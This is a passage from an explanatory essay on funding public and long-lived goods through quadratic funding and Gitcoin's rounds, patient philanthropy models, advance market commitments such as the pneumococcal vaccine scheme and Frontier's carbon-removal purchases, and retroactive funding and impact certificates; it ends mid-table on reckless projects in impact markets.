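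Mostly selfish donors who care a little about later people push funding up, because the formula adds together their concern. If 100 donors each value a dollar for later people at one cent, together they count later benefits in full. If 10,000 donors do so, they count later benefits a hundred times over, and the project receives far too much. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) similarly proves that quadratic funding exceeds the efficient amount if even one donor cares about another person who benefits. For a long-lived good, the excess makes up for some of what the unborn would have given, but the two errors would cancel only by luck.

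### Who supplies the matching money

Under quadratic funding with n equal donors, the sponsor pays all but 1/n of the cost, or 99 per cent if there are 100 donors. Buterin and colleagues accept that gifts to widely supported goods mainly show what people want and cover little of the cost. The scheme stops donors from free-riding on one another by using the sponsor's money.

A government could pay the subsidy, but if it taxed everybody to do so, donors would notice that their gifts raised their own tax bills. In one version, people may also pay to reduce a project's funding. Donors who take the tax into account then stop giving when another dollar would still bring two dollars of benefit. Selfish voters would approve such a tax only to fund as much of the good as people alive today want for themselves.

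The sponsor could also be a philanthropist with a limited budget. Buterin and colleagues suggest paying only a fraction of the full subsidy. If the fraction is a tenth and the group is large, donors stop when another dollar would still bring $10 of benefit to the group. That is a large shortfall, but without any match, 1,000 people who benefit equally would stop when another dollar would still bring $1,000. The philanthropist still needs a reason to pay, and other philanthropists can free-ride on the one who does.

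### Fake donors and cartels

The formula pays more for many small gifts than for one large gift, so it rewards anybody who can pose as many donors. If the sponsor pays a tenth of the formula's full amount, somebody who gives their own project $1 from each of 20 accounts pays $20 and receives $40.

A group of real people can do the same. If 100 members give $1,000 each to a project they own, it receives $1 million, and each member's share is $10,000. But a member who secretly gives nothing still receives $9,801 and saves $1,000, so each member gains by cheating the others. Buterin and colleagues expect many such cartels to collapse unless the members can watch and punish one another.

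Repeated funding rounds make a cartel easier to sustain because members can punish cheating in the next round. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) reported that participants in early rounds on the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin often backed one another's projects, which could be a sign of collusion.

### Gitcoin's rounds

Gitcoin began using quadratic funding in 2019, mainly for open-source software connected with Ethereum. In the first round, the Ethereum Foundation supplied $25,000 and 200 donors gave another $13,000. By June 2026, Gitcoin had distributed more than $60 million through its grants programme (Gitcoin, 2026).

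Fake accounts multiplied as the sums grew. Gitcoin estimated that 6.4 per cent of users were fake in round 11, in 2021, and 22.1 per cent in round 14, in 2022. Its *GR14 Governance Brief* reports that the platform disqualified 16,073 of the 44,886 contributors in round 14, about 6,000 more than it thought were fake, so it probably shut out thousands of real donors. Gitcoin calculated that the disqualifications kept $879,000 of matching money from being misallocated. Many of the fake donors gave from several accounts because they hoped projects would later hand out free digital tokens to their supporters, not because they wanted the matching money.

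Gitcoin also changed the formula several times. The subsidy can be written as a sum over pairs of donors, so it can be reduced for pairs who seem to be acting together. Gitcoin's *How do you prevent Sybil attacks?* says it adopted a formula of this kind, designed by Buterin, to weaken attacks by fake accounts. In round 12, it limited each project to 2.5 per cent of the pool. Ten of 758 projects hit the limit, which freed about $414,000 for the others.

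Genuine popularity also skewed the funding. Each round had a fixed matching pool, so a project with many supporters left less money for the others. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds, and six complained that the formula favoured the most popular projects. Donors rarely had time to read every project description, so they gave to names they knew.

Miller and colleagues designed a replacement, which Gitcoin introduced in late 2023. It compares groups of donors instead of individuals. For any two groups, a project earns a subsidy only if its supporters include people from each group who don't belong to the other. Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it treated everybody who gave to the same project as a group. Managers chose the new formula, or a blend of it and the old one, in 32 of the next 38 rounds, which paid out about $4 million. All eight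 interviewees thought it distributed money better, though one pointed out that it penalises people who independently judge the same projects to be good. Half of them worried that it gave people less reason to take part.

Neither formula makes donors look for goods whose benefits are distant or hard to see. After its October 2025 round, Gitcoin concluded that quadratic funding alone was "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers" of software infrastructure. That round distributed about $1.8 million, mostly by other methods, including rewards paid after a project succeeds. Its two main quadratic pools offered $300,000 in matching but attracted only $36,657 in donations. The previous round attracted $95,278, with three times as many projects.

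### What the sponsors wanted

*Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury* (2026), a history that a Gitcoin founder drafted with the AI model Claude, traces where the matching money came from. The Ethereum Foundation and small donors paid for the first six rounds. Cryptocurrency companies and investors followed in 2020 and 2021, among them Three Arrows Capital, a hedge fund that collapsed in 2022. The history describes a 2021 list of six reasons why sponsors gave. Only one was charity, and another was to prove that Ethereum could fund public goods.

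A strictly selfish company might sponsor public goods for publicity, but only while the publicity was valuable and only for goods that its customers noticed. Gitcoin's sponsors mostly paid for software that their own industry used.

The fund was almost entirely in cryptocurrency, so it was also exposed to cryptocurrency prices. It fell from just under $24 million in December 2024 to $10.2 million in July 2026. In early 2026, *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (Mathilda DV.eth 2026) proposed replacing the large rounds with smaller campaigns on a single theme, paid for by partners and investment returns so that Gitcoin could stop drawing down the fund. The *Q1 2026 Budget Report* (MathildaDV 2026) confirmed that the old programme would end in the second quarter. At a 4.5 per cent return, the whole fund would earn about $460,000 a year, a quarter of what the October 2025 round distributed.

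Other organisations still use the formula. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026) describes a round for security projects in May 2026. Wintermute, a trading firm, added $200,000 to it at the last minute.

### Patient and impatient donors

Like Gitcoin, any large donor must choose between spending its fund and spending only the returns. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) modelled donors to the same good who disagree about this choice. Each has a fixed sum to give and decides when to spend it. The more donors spend on the good at any one time, the less an extra dollar achieves. Impatient donors care less about benefits the later they arrive.

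Suppose an impatient donor has $150,000 and a patient donor has $90,000 to spend on the same good over three decades. The patient donor cares equally about each decade, and the impatient donor cares half as much about each decade as about the one before. Doubling their combined spending in a decade always adds the same benefit, and money earns no interest.

| Total spent on the good | First decade | Second decade | Third decade |
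|---|---|---|---|
| Patient donor controls all the money | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Both fix their plans at the start | $120,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Both decide decade by decade | $137,000 | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| Impatient donor controls all the money | $137,000 | $69,000 | $34,000 |

The patient donor spends nothing in the first decade, because the impatient donor already spends more than the patient donor thinks right. A dollar saved for the third decade, when the impatient donor will spend nothing, does much more good.

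If both have to fix their plans at the start, the impatient donor keeps $30,000 for the second decade. If they decide as they go, the impatient donor keeps only $13,000, knowing that the patient donor will fill most of the gap. Because the patient donor cannot undo what the other has already spent, first-decade spending is exactly what it would be if the impatient donor controlled all the money. Trammell calls this a first-mover advantage. In the full model, which has no fixed end date, donors who decide as they go can reach many equilibria, some of them efficient.

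Agranov, Kim and Yariv found a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment on a different kind of game, reported in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*. They paired people who discounted the future at different rates. When the rates differed a lot, impatient players often earned more at first and patient players earned more from then on.

Waiting is most valuable to a patient donor with a small share of the money, since impatient donors will have spent nearly everything by the time the patient donor gives. Trammell found that the advantage of acting patiently typically grows without limit as that share approaches zero. In some circumstances, the best strategy for patient philanthropists in the model is to invest for centuries. The model also suggests that laws requiring charitable funds to pay out a minimum each year could be harmful from a patient donor's point of view.

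*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* objects that waiting is worthwhile only if investments grow faster than the economy, and that recipients could invest the money themselves. A fund that waits for centuries also has a commitment problem, because later trustees may spend it on something else. Waiting works only for goods that people can still buy later, so a fund that waits until 2150 cannot prevent a catastrophe in 2050.

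Trammell's donors have already set money aside for the public good, so they are not strictly selfish, but their impatience has a similar effect to selfishness. Mostly selfish donors who want results in their own lifetimes can spend freely and leave later needs to donors who care more about the future.

### A rule for how much to give

Trammell's model takes each donor's budget as given. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a rule for setting that budget in *Distributed public goods provision*. Under this rule, you give 100 times what you personally would gain if the good had 1 per cent more funding. If Wikipedia is worth $1,000 a year to you and would be worth $1,000.10 with 1 per cent more funding, you would gain 10 cents and so give $10 a year.

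If a good receives y dollars in total, 1 per cent more is y/100 dollars, which is worth MBᵢ × y/100 to person i. Under Christiano's rule, each person therefore gives MBᵢ × y. If everybody follows the rule, their gifts add up to y only when their marginal benefits add up to 1, which is Samuelson's rule. Quadratic funding leads selfish donors to the same total, but Christiano's rule needs no sponsor. In the example where 60 per cent of the benefit goes to later people, each of the ten would give $160,000 under Christiano's rule and $16,000 under quadratic funding.

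Christiano also proved that if newcomers lie about what they want and so push funding up, the extra payments by people who follow the rule never exceed their extra benefit. The proof assumes that each additional dollar does less good than the last.

The rule gives a selfish person no reason to follow it, as Christiano says. Someone who gives Wikipedia $10 gets back far less than a cent in better articles, and nobody can check whether a person who gives $1 is telling the truth about what the site is worth to them. Christiano presents the rule as a form of generosity. A mostly selfish person might give $10 on that basis, but probably not $160,000.

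For long-lived goods, the rule has the same problem as quadratic funding. If followers count only their own benefit, a good that provides nine tenths of its benefit to later people gets a tenth of the efficient amount. Followers could also count the value they place on later people's benefits, but if 10,000 of them each counted one cent for every dollar of those benefits, together they would again count the benefits a hundred times over, this time at their own expense.

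## Advance market commitments: promising to buy a vaccine before it exists

In an advance market commitment, a sponsor promises to pay a set price for any product that meets a published specification, before anyone has made one. In 2004, the economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed using these commitments to pay for vaccines against diseases like malaria, which mainly affect poor countries. Even strictly selfish companies can develop the vaccines, but the scheme needs a sponsor who isn't strictly selfish, because the sponsor pays for something that mostly benefits others.

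### Why firms invest too little in knowledge

Knowledge is a long-lived public good. Once someone works out how to make a vaccine, people can use the method for centuries. The company that paid for the research collects only a small part of the method's value, because patents expire, rivals copy the idea and most customers pay less than the product is worth to them. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that American innovators captured about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001.

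A company that expects to capture 2.2 per cent of an innovation worth $1 billion will develop it only if the cost is below $22 million. Nordhaus's figure is an average for innovations that companies did make, so it doesn't measure how many they never attempted.

The share is also small for the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects children against a common cause of pneumonia. Its sponsors' economic advisers calculated that each dose saves about 0.063 years of healthy life. If a healthy year is worth one year's average income in the countries that received the vaccine, or $1,638, a dose is worth about $103. Manufacturers received about $4.25 a dose, or 4 per cent of that value, and had to cover their costs from this payment.

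### Why the price falls once a vaccine exists

Suppose a company must spend $500 million on research and a factory to supply 200 million doses of a new vaccine. Each dose then costs $2 to make and is worth $20 to the countries that need it. Any price between $4.50 and $20 would leave both sides better off.

However, the two sides bargain after the company has spent the $500 million. By then the company would rather sell at $2.10 than not sell at all, and governments have a strong reason to push for that price because their voters dislike expensive medicines.

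Now suppose that donors sign a contract to add $3 to every dose if the company charges countries only $2.

| | No promise | Binding promise |
|---|---|---|
| Company receives per dose | $2.10 | $5.00 |
| Income above production cost | $20 million | $600 million |
| Research and factory | $500 million | $500 million |
| Company's gain or loss | −$480 million | +$100 million |

Without the promise, the company expects to lose money and never starts developing the vaccine. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) analyses this as a hold-up problem. The same kind of commitment problem stops later generations from repaying earlier ones, but a vaccine buyer is already alive and can sign a legally enforceable contract.

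The price limit also matters, because without it a company with a patent and no competitors might charge $15 a dose, and the poorest countries would go without.

### The pneumococcal commitment

When donors chose pneumococcal disease for the first such commitment, the World Health Organization estimated that the disease killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Italy pledged $635 million, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each, according to *How the pneumococcal AMC works* by Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. The World Bank collected the money and held it on its own balance sheet.

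The scheme began in 2009. Companies competed for ten-year contracts under which Gavi and the receiving countries paid at most $3.50 a dose. The $1.5 billion fund paid an extra $3.50 for each of roughly the first fifth of the doses, so the subsidy averaged 75 cents a dose over a whole contract.

A company's share of the fund depended on how much it agreed to supply. The planners expected countries to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million received 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. Without this rule, a single company with a small factory could have collected the whole fund, and building a larger factory would only have let it collect the money sooner.

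| Company | Years of contracts | Doses promised per year | Share of the fund | Lowest price per dose by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSK | 2010, 2011, 2013 | 72 million | $540 million | $3.05 |
| Pfizer | 2010, 2011, 2013, 2018 | 93 million | $697.5 million | $2.90 |
| Serum Institute of India | 2020 | 10 million | $75 million | $2.00 |

The figures for GSK and Pfizer come from Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* for 2019. The Serum Institute's terms appear in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020).

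Purchases grew from 7 million doses in 2010 to 161 million in 2019, when 60 countries were using the vaccine. Gavi's *The fight against pneumonia in five charts* estimates that the vaccine had reached 438 million children and averted 1.2 million deaths by the end of 2023.

An independent model suggests that the vaccine saved fewer children than Gavi estimates. *Re-evaluating the impact and cost-effectiveness of pneumococcal conjugate vaccine introduction* estimated that the vaccine could prevent 697,000 deaths in 112 countries among children born between 2000 and 2030, with a plausible range of 359,000 to 1.04 million. Gavi's estimate is above the top of that range, even though it covers fewer countries and a shorter period.

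The $1.5 billion fund also covered only part of the cost. In 2019, Gavi spent $448 million on the vaccine, $74 million of it from the fund and the rest from its general budget.

### What the donors' citizens paid

Italy's pledge came to less than $11 per Italian. Italian taxpayers gained almost nothing personally, since pneumococcal vaccines were already on sale in rich countries, so a strictly selfish electorate would have refused, though a mostly selfish one might not have. If the fund deserves credit for only a tenth of 700,000 lives saved, and Italy for its 42 per cent share of the fund, each Italian paid less than $11 towards saving about 30,000 children. Someone who would never spend $2,000 to save one stranger might still vote for that, because the tax makes everyone else contribute too.

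The companies built factories for customers they would otherwise have served late or not at all. They did not need such concern to do this, because the contracts made it profitable.

### Whether the vaccines would have come anyway

Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped to design the scheme, assess it in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). They accept that nobody knows what would have happened without it. But they argue that at the initial prices the vaccine cost only $83 per year of healthy life gained, so the scheme was worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it got the vaccine to children sooner.

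They also compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it by 2018, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost. If the commitment caused the whole difference, the $1.24 billion that GSK and Pfizer were due from the fund comes to about $100 for each of those years, plus the ordinary cost of the extra doses.

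A comparison with only one other vaccine is weak evidence, because the two differed in their makers and in how much countries wanted them. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside researchers' reviews of the assessment, calls for further checks on its estimates. Gavi's final evaluation, which used three other vaccines for comparison, concluded more cautiously that the scheme probably raised coverage but that demand might have been high without it.

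The evidence that the scheme encouraged research is weaker still. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on the market since 2000. Versions that covered the strains common in poor countries were already in late trials when donors made their pledges. The final evaluation found no evidence that the scheme sped up the development of new vaccines, though it did encourage companies to pack several doses in one vial, which made the vaccines cheaper to supply.

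The pneumococcal scheme therefore mainly tested whether a promise to buy leads companies to build factories. It did not test Kremer and Glennerster's original idea of drawing companies into research on a vaccine that did not yet exist.

The factories were also too small at first. MSF reports shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. GSK and Pfizer expanded only enough to meet their contracts, which Gavi had based on forecasts that proved too low.

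### Whether the price was too high

MSF argues that the scheme gave GSK and Pfizer more than they needed. Neither company had to disclose its costs, and MSF believes that better-informed negotiators could have set a lower price.

The scheme's designers reply that paying too little is a much worse mistake than paying too much. In an online appendix, Kremer and colleagues compare the $3.50 price with a price of $2, which would have saved $1.50 a dose but might have led the companies to refuse. Whether the lower price would have been worth that risk depends on how much good the savings could do elsewhere.

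| Cost of a year of healthy life through other health programmes | $2 is better only if the chance of refusal is below |
|---|---|
| $1,638 | 1.5% |
| $500 | 5.4% |
| $150 | 25.4% |

The argument is strong if other programmes are expensive, but much weaker if donors could save a healthy year of life elsewhere for $150. It also sets no clear limit on the price. The same reasoning would justify raising the price from $3.50 to $5 to remove a small chance that the company refuses, and a company that knows its customer thinks this way has a reason to sound reluctant to accept less.

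Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less, because both kept supplying after prices fell to around $3. By 2019, GSK and Pfizer had agreed to supply 1.65 billion doses, so each extra dollar per dose costs $1.65 billion, more than the whole fund. But lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more per dose, and the US government was paying $137.

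Competition might have lowered the price, but the Serum Institute's competing vaccine did not qualify until December 2019. Usher (2020) reports in *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* that two days after the company signed its contract, donors moved the remaining money to a similar fund for COVID-19 vaccines. Health Policy Watch's *US$ 8.8 Billion Pledged for Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* gives the amount as $177.5 million. Existing contracts remained binding, but a company that had hoped to qualify a year later would have found no money left, because a promise to buy protects only companies with a contract or a legal claim on the fund.

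### Frontier and carbon removal

Removing carbon dioxide from the air benefits the whole world, but much more slowly than a vaccine, which protects children within weeks. Frontier, a group of corporate buyers that includes Stripe, Google and Shopify, copied the pneumococcal scheme in 2022 and promised to buy about $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030. In 2026 it raised the total to $1.8 billion, with new buyers such as Anthropic and contracts that can run until 2040 (Frontier, *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*, 2026).

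By October 2026, Frontier's buyers had contracted to spend $679 million on about 1.84 million tonnes of removal, according to Frontier's *Progress*. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5 per cent, and Frontier warns that some of the rest may arrive late or never. But deliveries are growing quickly, and more than two-thirds of the delivered tonnes came after November 2025.

These quantities are too small to affect the climate. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so everything Frontier has contracted for would offset about 24 minutes of emissions. The average price is about $370 a tonne, nearly twice the Biden administration's $190 estimate of the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. Frontier's purchases make sense only if companies learn from them how to remove carbon much more cheaply.

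If they do, the gain could be very large. Frontier expects the methods it supports to cost between $60 and $300 a tonne at large scale. Suppose the world eventually removes a billion tonnes a year at $100 each, and that each tonne would otherwise have done $190 of harm. The net gain would be $90 billion a year. Frontier's $1.8 billion would pay for itself if it brought that gain forward by about a week, or by about two weeks if the gain starts around 2050 and the interest rate is 3 per cent.

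It's difficult to say whether the purchases are having this effect. Frontier's *Annual update 2024* says its buyers were the first customers of 26 of the 33 young companies they had bought from in advance. The number of companies working on carbon removal has grown from about a dozen in 2022 to hundreds now. But more than 350 other corporate buyers have entered the market since 2022, and several governments have passed laws that create demand, so Frontier's purchases can't explain all of this growth.

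Frontier's promise is also looser than the pneumococcal one. Gavi published a specification and a price, and any company that met the terms could compete for a contract, whereas Frontier evaluates companies individually and chooses among them. Bebbington (2024) acknowledges in *Publishing Frontier's offtake agreement template* that the pledge will work as intended only once buyers and suppliers have signed contracts. Under most of these contracts, Frontier pays for each tonne only after the supplier has delivered it and met the agreed criteria.

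The buyers are companies, which can count the tonnes towards their own climate targets and take credit for supporting a new industry. ESG News' *Frontier Secures $915 Million from Google, Anthropic and Tech Buyers* describes such purchases as critical to companies' plans to reach net zero emissions. But those plans are mostly voluntary, and a strictly selfish company could buy cheaper credits or none.

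Private buyers also cannot fund carbon removal on a large scale. Frontier estimates that removing billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide would require hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which only governments could raise or require others to spend. It now favours projects in places where laws are likely to cover the cost after its own contracts end. A Frontier contract protects a company from hold-up only until 2040 at the latest, so a company that builds a plant to run until 2060 must still guess what later governments will pay.

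### How far ahead a promise can reach

A promise has to be larger if success is unlikely. In the earlier example, suppose $100 million of the company's $500 million goes on research with a one-in-four chance of success, and the company builds the $400 million factory only if the research succeeds. The donors' $600 million is no longer enough, because a one-in-four chance of gaining $200 million is worth only $50 million, which is less than the research costs. They would have to promise at least $800 million, or $4 a dose. They would pay nothing three times out of four, so their average cost would be $200 million.

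Delay raises the figure further. If the research took thirty years and investors wanted a return of 5 per cent a year, the donors would have to promise about $2.1 billion, or nearly $11 a dose. The vaccine would still be worth buying at that price, since each dose is worth $20. But the company would also have to believe that the donors would still exist in thirty years and honour the contract.

Politicians are unlikely to make such promises. Kremer and colleagues note that a commitment to buy a distant product costs little until somebody invents it, but gives politicians no success to announce before they leave office. They suggest launching several commitments together, so that quick successes help win support for the slower ones. Companies with a product almost ready also have more reason to lobby for a commitment than companies with only an idea, which pushes donors towards products that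 might have been developed anyway.

The sponsor must also be able to describe the product well in advance. A vaccine specification can list the strains to cover and the number of doses in a vial. The further off the product is, the more likely the specification will miss something or the need will disappear. Kremer and colleagues give the example of a malaria vaccine that arrives after genetic modification has wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. They suggest that recipient countries should pay a small part of the price, so that donors don't buy a product that meets every requirement but nobody wants.

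Much basic research fails this test because nobody knows beforehand what it will discover, so a sponsor who wants to reward it has to judge it afterward. Preventing a catastrophe is also hard to specify, because the buyer receives no product. But some tools for preventing one are easy to describe. For example, a government could promise today to buy the prototype vaccines that Shulman and Thornley recommend, choosing the first vaccine for each virus family to pass an agreed set of trials.

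## Retroactive funding and impact certificates

An advance market commitment works only if the sponsor can describe the product beforehand. Retroactive funding doesn't require this. A funder promises to reward projects that turn out well and decides afterwards which ones did. Investors pay for the projects now in exchange for a share of any reward, so the people doing the work get money early and the funder pays only for successes.

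Suppose a project costs $10,000, has a one-in-four chance of success, and would earn a $60,000 reward if it succeeded. An investor who pays the whole cost in return for the whole reward can expect $15,000 on average, a profit of $5,000. That is enough to attract a strictly selfish investor, whatever the project is for.

The funder can gain too if investors are better than it is at picking projects. Suppose only one in six of the funder's own $10,000 grants would succeed, so each success would cost it $60,000. If it offers a reward of $50,000 instead, it saves $10,000 per success, and an investor who picks winners one time in four still expects a profit of $2,500 per project. If investors also succeeded only one time in six, no reward below $60,000 would attract them, and the scheme would save the funder the work of choosing projects but no money.

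### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano proposed "certificates of impact" in 2014. Anyone who does something good can issue and sell a certificate for it, and people who accept the system treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the deed. They should therefore pay as much for the certificate as they would have paid to make the deed happen. Investors can buy certificates and resell them later.

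Vitalik Buterin later promoted a similar idea as retroactive public goods funding, arguing that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful." Astral Codex Ten's *Lewis Carroll Invented Retroactive Public Goods Funding In 1894* counts at least five independent inventions of it, including social impact bonds, which an economist in New Zealand proposed in 1988.

Trading certificates requires a record of who owns them, or a project could sell the same success twice. Network Goods describes one such record, the hypercert, a digital certificate that can track a project's early funders and those who rewarded it later. A later funder can then reward the early funders as well as the people who did the work.

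### Optimism's rounds

Optimism runs a network that processes transactions for Ethereum. In October 2021, 22 voters divided $1 million among 58 projects that had already helped Optimism or Ethereum. Buterin's *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021) called this the first major experiment of its kind. *RetroPGF/RF Evolution & Numbers*, by members of the online group LamprosDAO, tabulates the six rounds that followed.

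| Round | Rewards | Voters | What it rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 million OP | 74 | Core software, tools and education |
| 3 | 30 million OP | 146 | Software, governance, tools and wider use |
| 4 | 10 million OP | 133 | Applications that brought activity to the network |
| 5 | 8 million OP | 111 | Core software |
| 6 | 2.4 million OP | 178 | Work on Optimism's own governance |
| 7 | Up to 16 million OP | Not reported | Applications and developer tools |

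*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025) puts Optimism's total retroactive funding at more than $100 million. Optimism paid the projects directly, without investors, so it tested only the last step, in which a funder pays for finished work. The first round cannot have caused the work it rewarded, because people had done that work before any reward existed. Later rounds could encourage work only if people expected more rounds to come.

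Agreeing on what had been useful turned out to be hard. According to *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025), Optimism moved from quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same project uses more of a voter's credits than the last, to averaging voters' scores and then to using medians. By the seventh round, people voted on formulas that measured each project's effect. Optimism concluded in *RetroPGF 3 learnings reflections* that the third round overwhelmed voters and lacked comparable measures of impact. In 2024 the programme paid 20 million OP to more than 400 builders, but Optimism admitted in *Retro Funding 2025* that the programme "still fails to reliably support important contributions."

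Nobody knows whether the rewards led anyone to do more. *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, by analysts who had worked with Optimism since the second round, reports that they struggled in both 2023 and 2024 to measure the success of the funding itself. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, lists measuring results among the unsolved problems of Ethereum's funding schemes, which have together distributed more than $150 million.

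Optimism's *850M OP Dedicated to the Evolution of Retro Funding* (2024) announced a reserve of 850 million OP for future rewards. In July 2025, a vote on the Optimism Foundation's *S8 Retro Funding Mission* (2025) approved another round of up to 1.35 million OP. But Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) reports that the programme paused and started no new rounds in the year to April 2026. Optimism had committed 81.4 million OP, less than a tenth of the reserve, and forecast no payments from it in the following year. Meanwhile, it was using up to half of the network's revenue to buy back its own tokens.

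Optimism had a commercial motive to reward developers, because their work attracts users to its network. A selfish sponsor pays only while the rewards serve its strategy, and Optimism's strategy had shifted towards winning financial companies as customers. The unspent tokens are still officially reserved for rewards, but a developer who worked through 2025 in the hope of receiving some had no claim to them.

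### Trials with investors

Manifund, a philanthropic start-up, built a website where investors could buy shares in charitable projects. In March 2023, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and the forecasting site Manifold ran a trial on it. They promised at least $20,000 in rewards for projects related to forecasting, and investors put $33,220 into 18 of them.

Six months later, five judges valued the projects, and the organisers offered the median valuation for each. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results* reports that these offers totalled $21,125 and that only one project would have made money for its investors. The organisers then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three. Investors received less than that total because founders had kept some of the shares.

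The investors' choices also disappointed the organisers. The best-funded project received $8,000 to subsidise betting on a prediction market, which the judges saw little need for. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site built around forecasts, because its founder valued it at $20,000. The founder built it anyway, and the judges valued it at $6,000, which would have made it the second most successful project. Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10.

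Only people rich enough to count as accredited investors under American securities rules could take part. They could win real money, but the trial was a poor test of selfish investing. Alexander had said the rewards would total at most $40,000, yet investors paid prices that valued the projects at a total of about $45,000. Even the largest possible payout would have left them with a loss on average, so they were either too confident in their choices or partly making a gift.

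The next Astral Codex Ten round, in 2024, opened the market to everybody but paid winnings only in charity dollars, which investors could give to other charities but not spend on themselves. This avoided the securities rules, but it gave a strictly selfish person no reason to invest. Twelve projects raised about $50,000. According to Manifund, about $17,000 of that came from a donor who gave volunteers $500 each to invest, and some of the volunteers disliked being asked to seek a profit.

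Alexander had already given $1.35 million in ordinary grants to the proposals he thought best, so this market offered only the ones he had passed over. In principle, that is a good test of whether investors can spot promising proposals that a funder misses, but few investors took part.

Between November 2023 and February 2024, a separate fund paid $16,000 to 12 projects connected with Manifold. The best of them had raised nothing from investors beforehand, and Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well. It had not yet found a case in which certificates improved funding decisions.

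In a later retrospective, *What happened to impact markets*, Manifund says its plan to prove the idea through small trials "didn't pan out" because the complication isn't worth it for small projects. It still thinks impact markets are the best known way to coordinate large-scale philanthropy. In the meantime, it suggests that founders start ordinary companies, sell shares to early funders and collect prizes from large ones. Company law would then determine how founders and investors divide a prize, but it would not oblige anyone to award one.

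### What a success is worth

The judges in the 2023 trial found it hard to value even a project that had gone well. One investor had paid $300 for all the shares in a University of Maryland course on rationality and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The founder expected about 10 students and got 60. Alexander calculated that the course might be worth $100,000 if a few of them went on to give generously or do valuable work. Most judges valued it at $5,000 to $10,000. The investor received $7,500, and the founder, who had sold all the shares, received none of it.

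The judges disagreed even more about an unfinished project to build an impact market for journalism in India. One thought it deserved $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000. Alexander let its founder and main investor either take the $1,000 or try to sell later for up to $10,000, with nothing if the project failed.

Another difficulty is deciding how much a funder should pay. In a comment on Manifund's announcement of the 2024 round, a critic gave the example of a project that costs $1 and is worth $10 to a funder. With a grant, the funder would pay $1 and have $9 left for other projects. If it paid the full value afterwards, investors or founders would keep the $9 as profit.

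To avoid this, buyers in the 2024 round were supposed to pay what they would have granted beforehand, divided by the chance of success they would have assumed. A buyer who would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50 per cent chance of going well would pay $40,000 once it had. A buyer who thought the $10,000 project had a one-in-six chance of success would pay $60,000, but one who agreed with the investor that the chance was one in four would pay only $40,000, leaving the investor no expected profit. Selfish investors would therefore look for projects whose chances buyers underrate.

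The rule needs a price ceiling, though. If a project costs $10 and the buyer gave it a 1 per cent chance of doing $100 worth of good, the rule sets the price at $1,000, but no sensible buyer would pay more than $100.

### Whether the buyers turn up

In 2023 the organisers paid more than the minimum they had promised. In the 2024 round, the prospective buyers were the next round of Astral Codex Ten grants and four philanthropic funds. Two of the funds focused on humanity's long-term future, one on animal welfare and one on strengthening the effective altruism movement. The buyers were due to judge the projects in 2025. Manifund's retrospective does not state whether they bought anything, and it remains unclear whether investors were paid.

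The buyers had made few firm commitments. Astral Codex Ten warned investors that a certificate could become worthless if no buyer found the project interesting, if Alexander stopped making grants, or if the other funders ran short of money. Alexander also ruled out buying any certificate he thought was worth less than half its starting price.

A firmer contract for retroactive funding would be difficult to write. The funder does not specify the result in advance, so it can reward discoveries that nobody foresaw, but a court has nothing to enforce. Gavi's contracts for pneumococcal vaccine specified a product and a price, so a court could decide whether Gavi owed the money.

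A funder could instead give a fixed sum to a trustee who must spend all of it on the best results. Investors would then know that the money would be paid out, but not how many others would compete for it. If investors put $100,000 in total into projects competing for a $60,000 fund, they lose 40 cents on the dollar on average.

### Gambles that do harm

The main objection to impact markets is that an investor can lose only the money invested, but a project can do unlimited harm. Suppose the $10,000 project can be run in two ways. A success is worth $100,000 to the world, and the funder still pays $60,000 for it.

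| | Careful version | Reckless version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of a disaster that does $200,000 of harm | None | 50% |
| Investor's expected profit | $5,000 | $20,000 |
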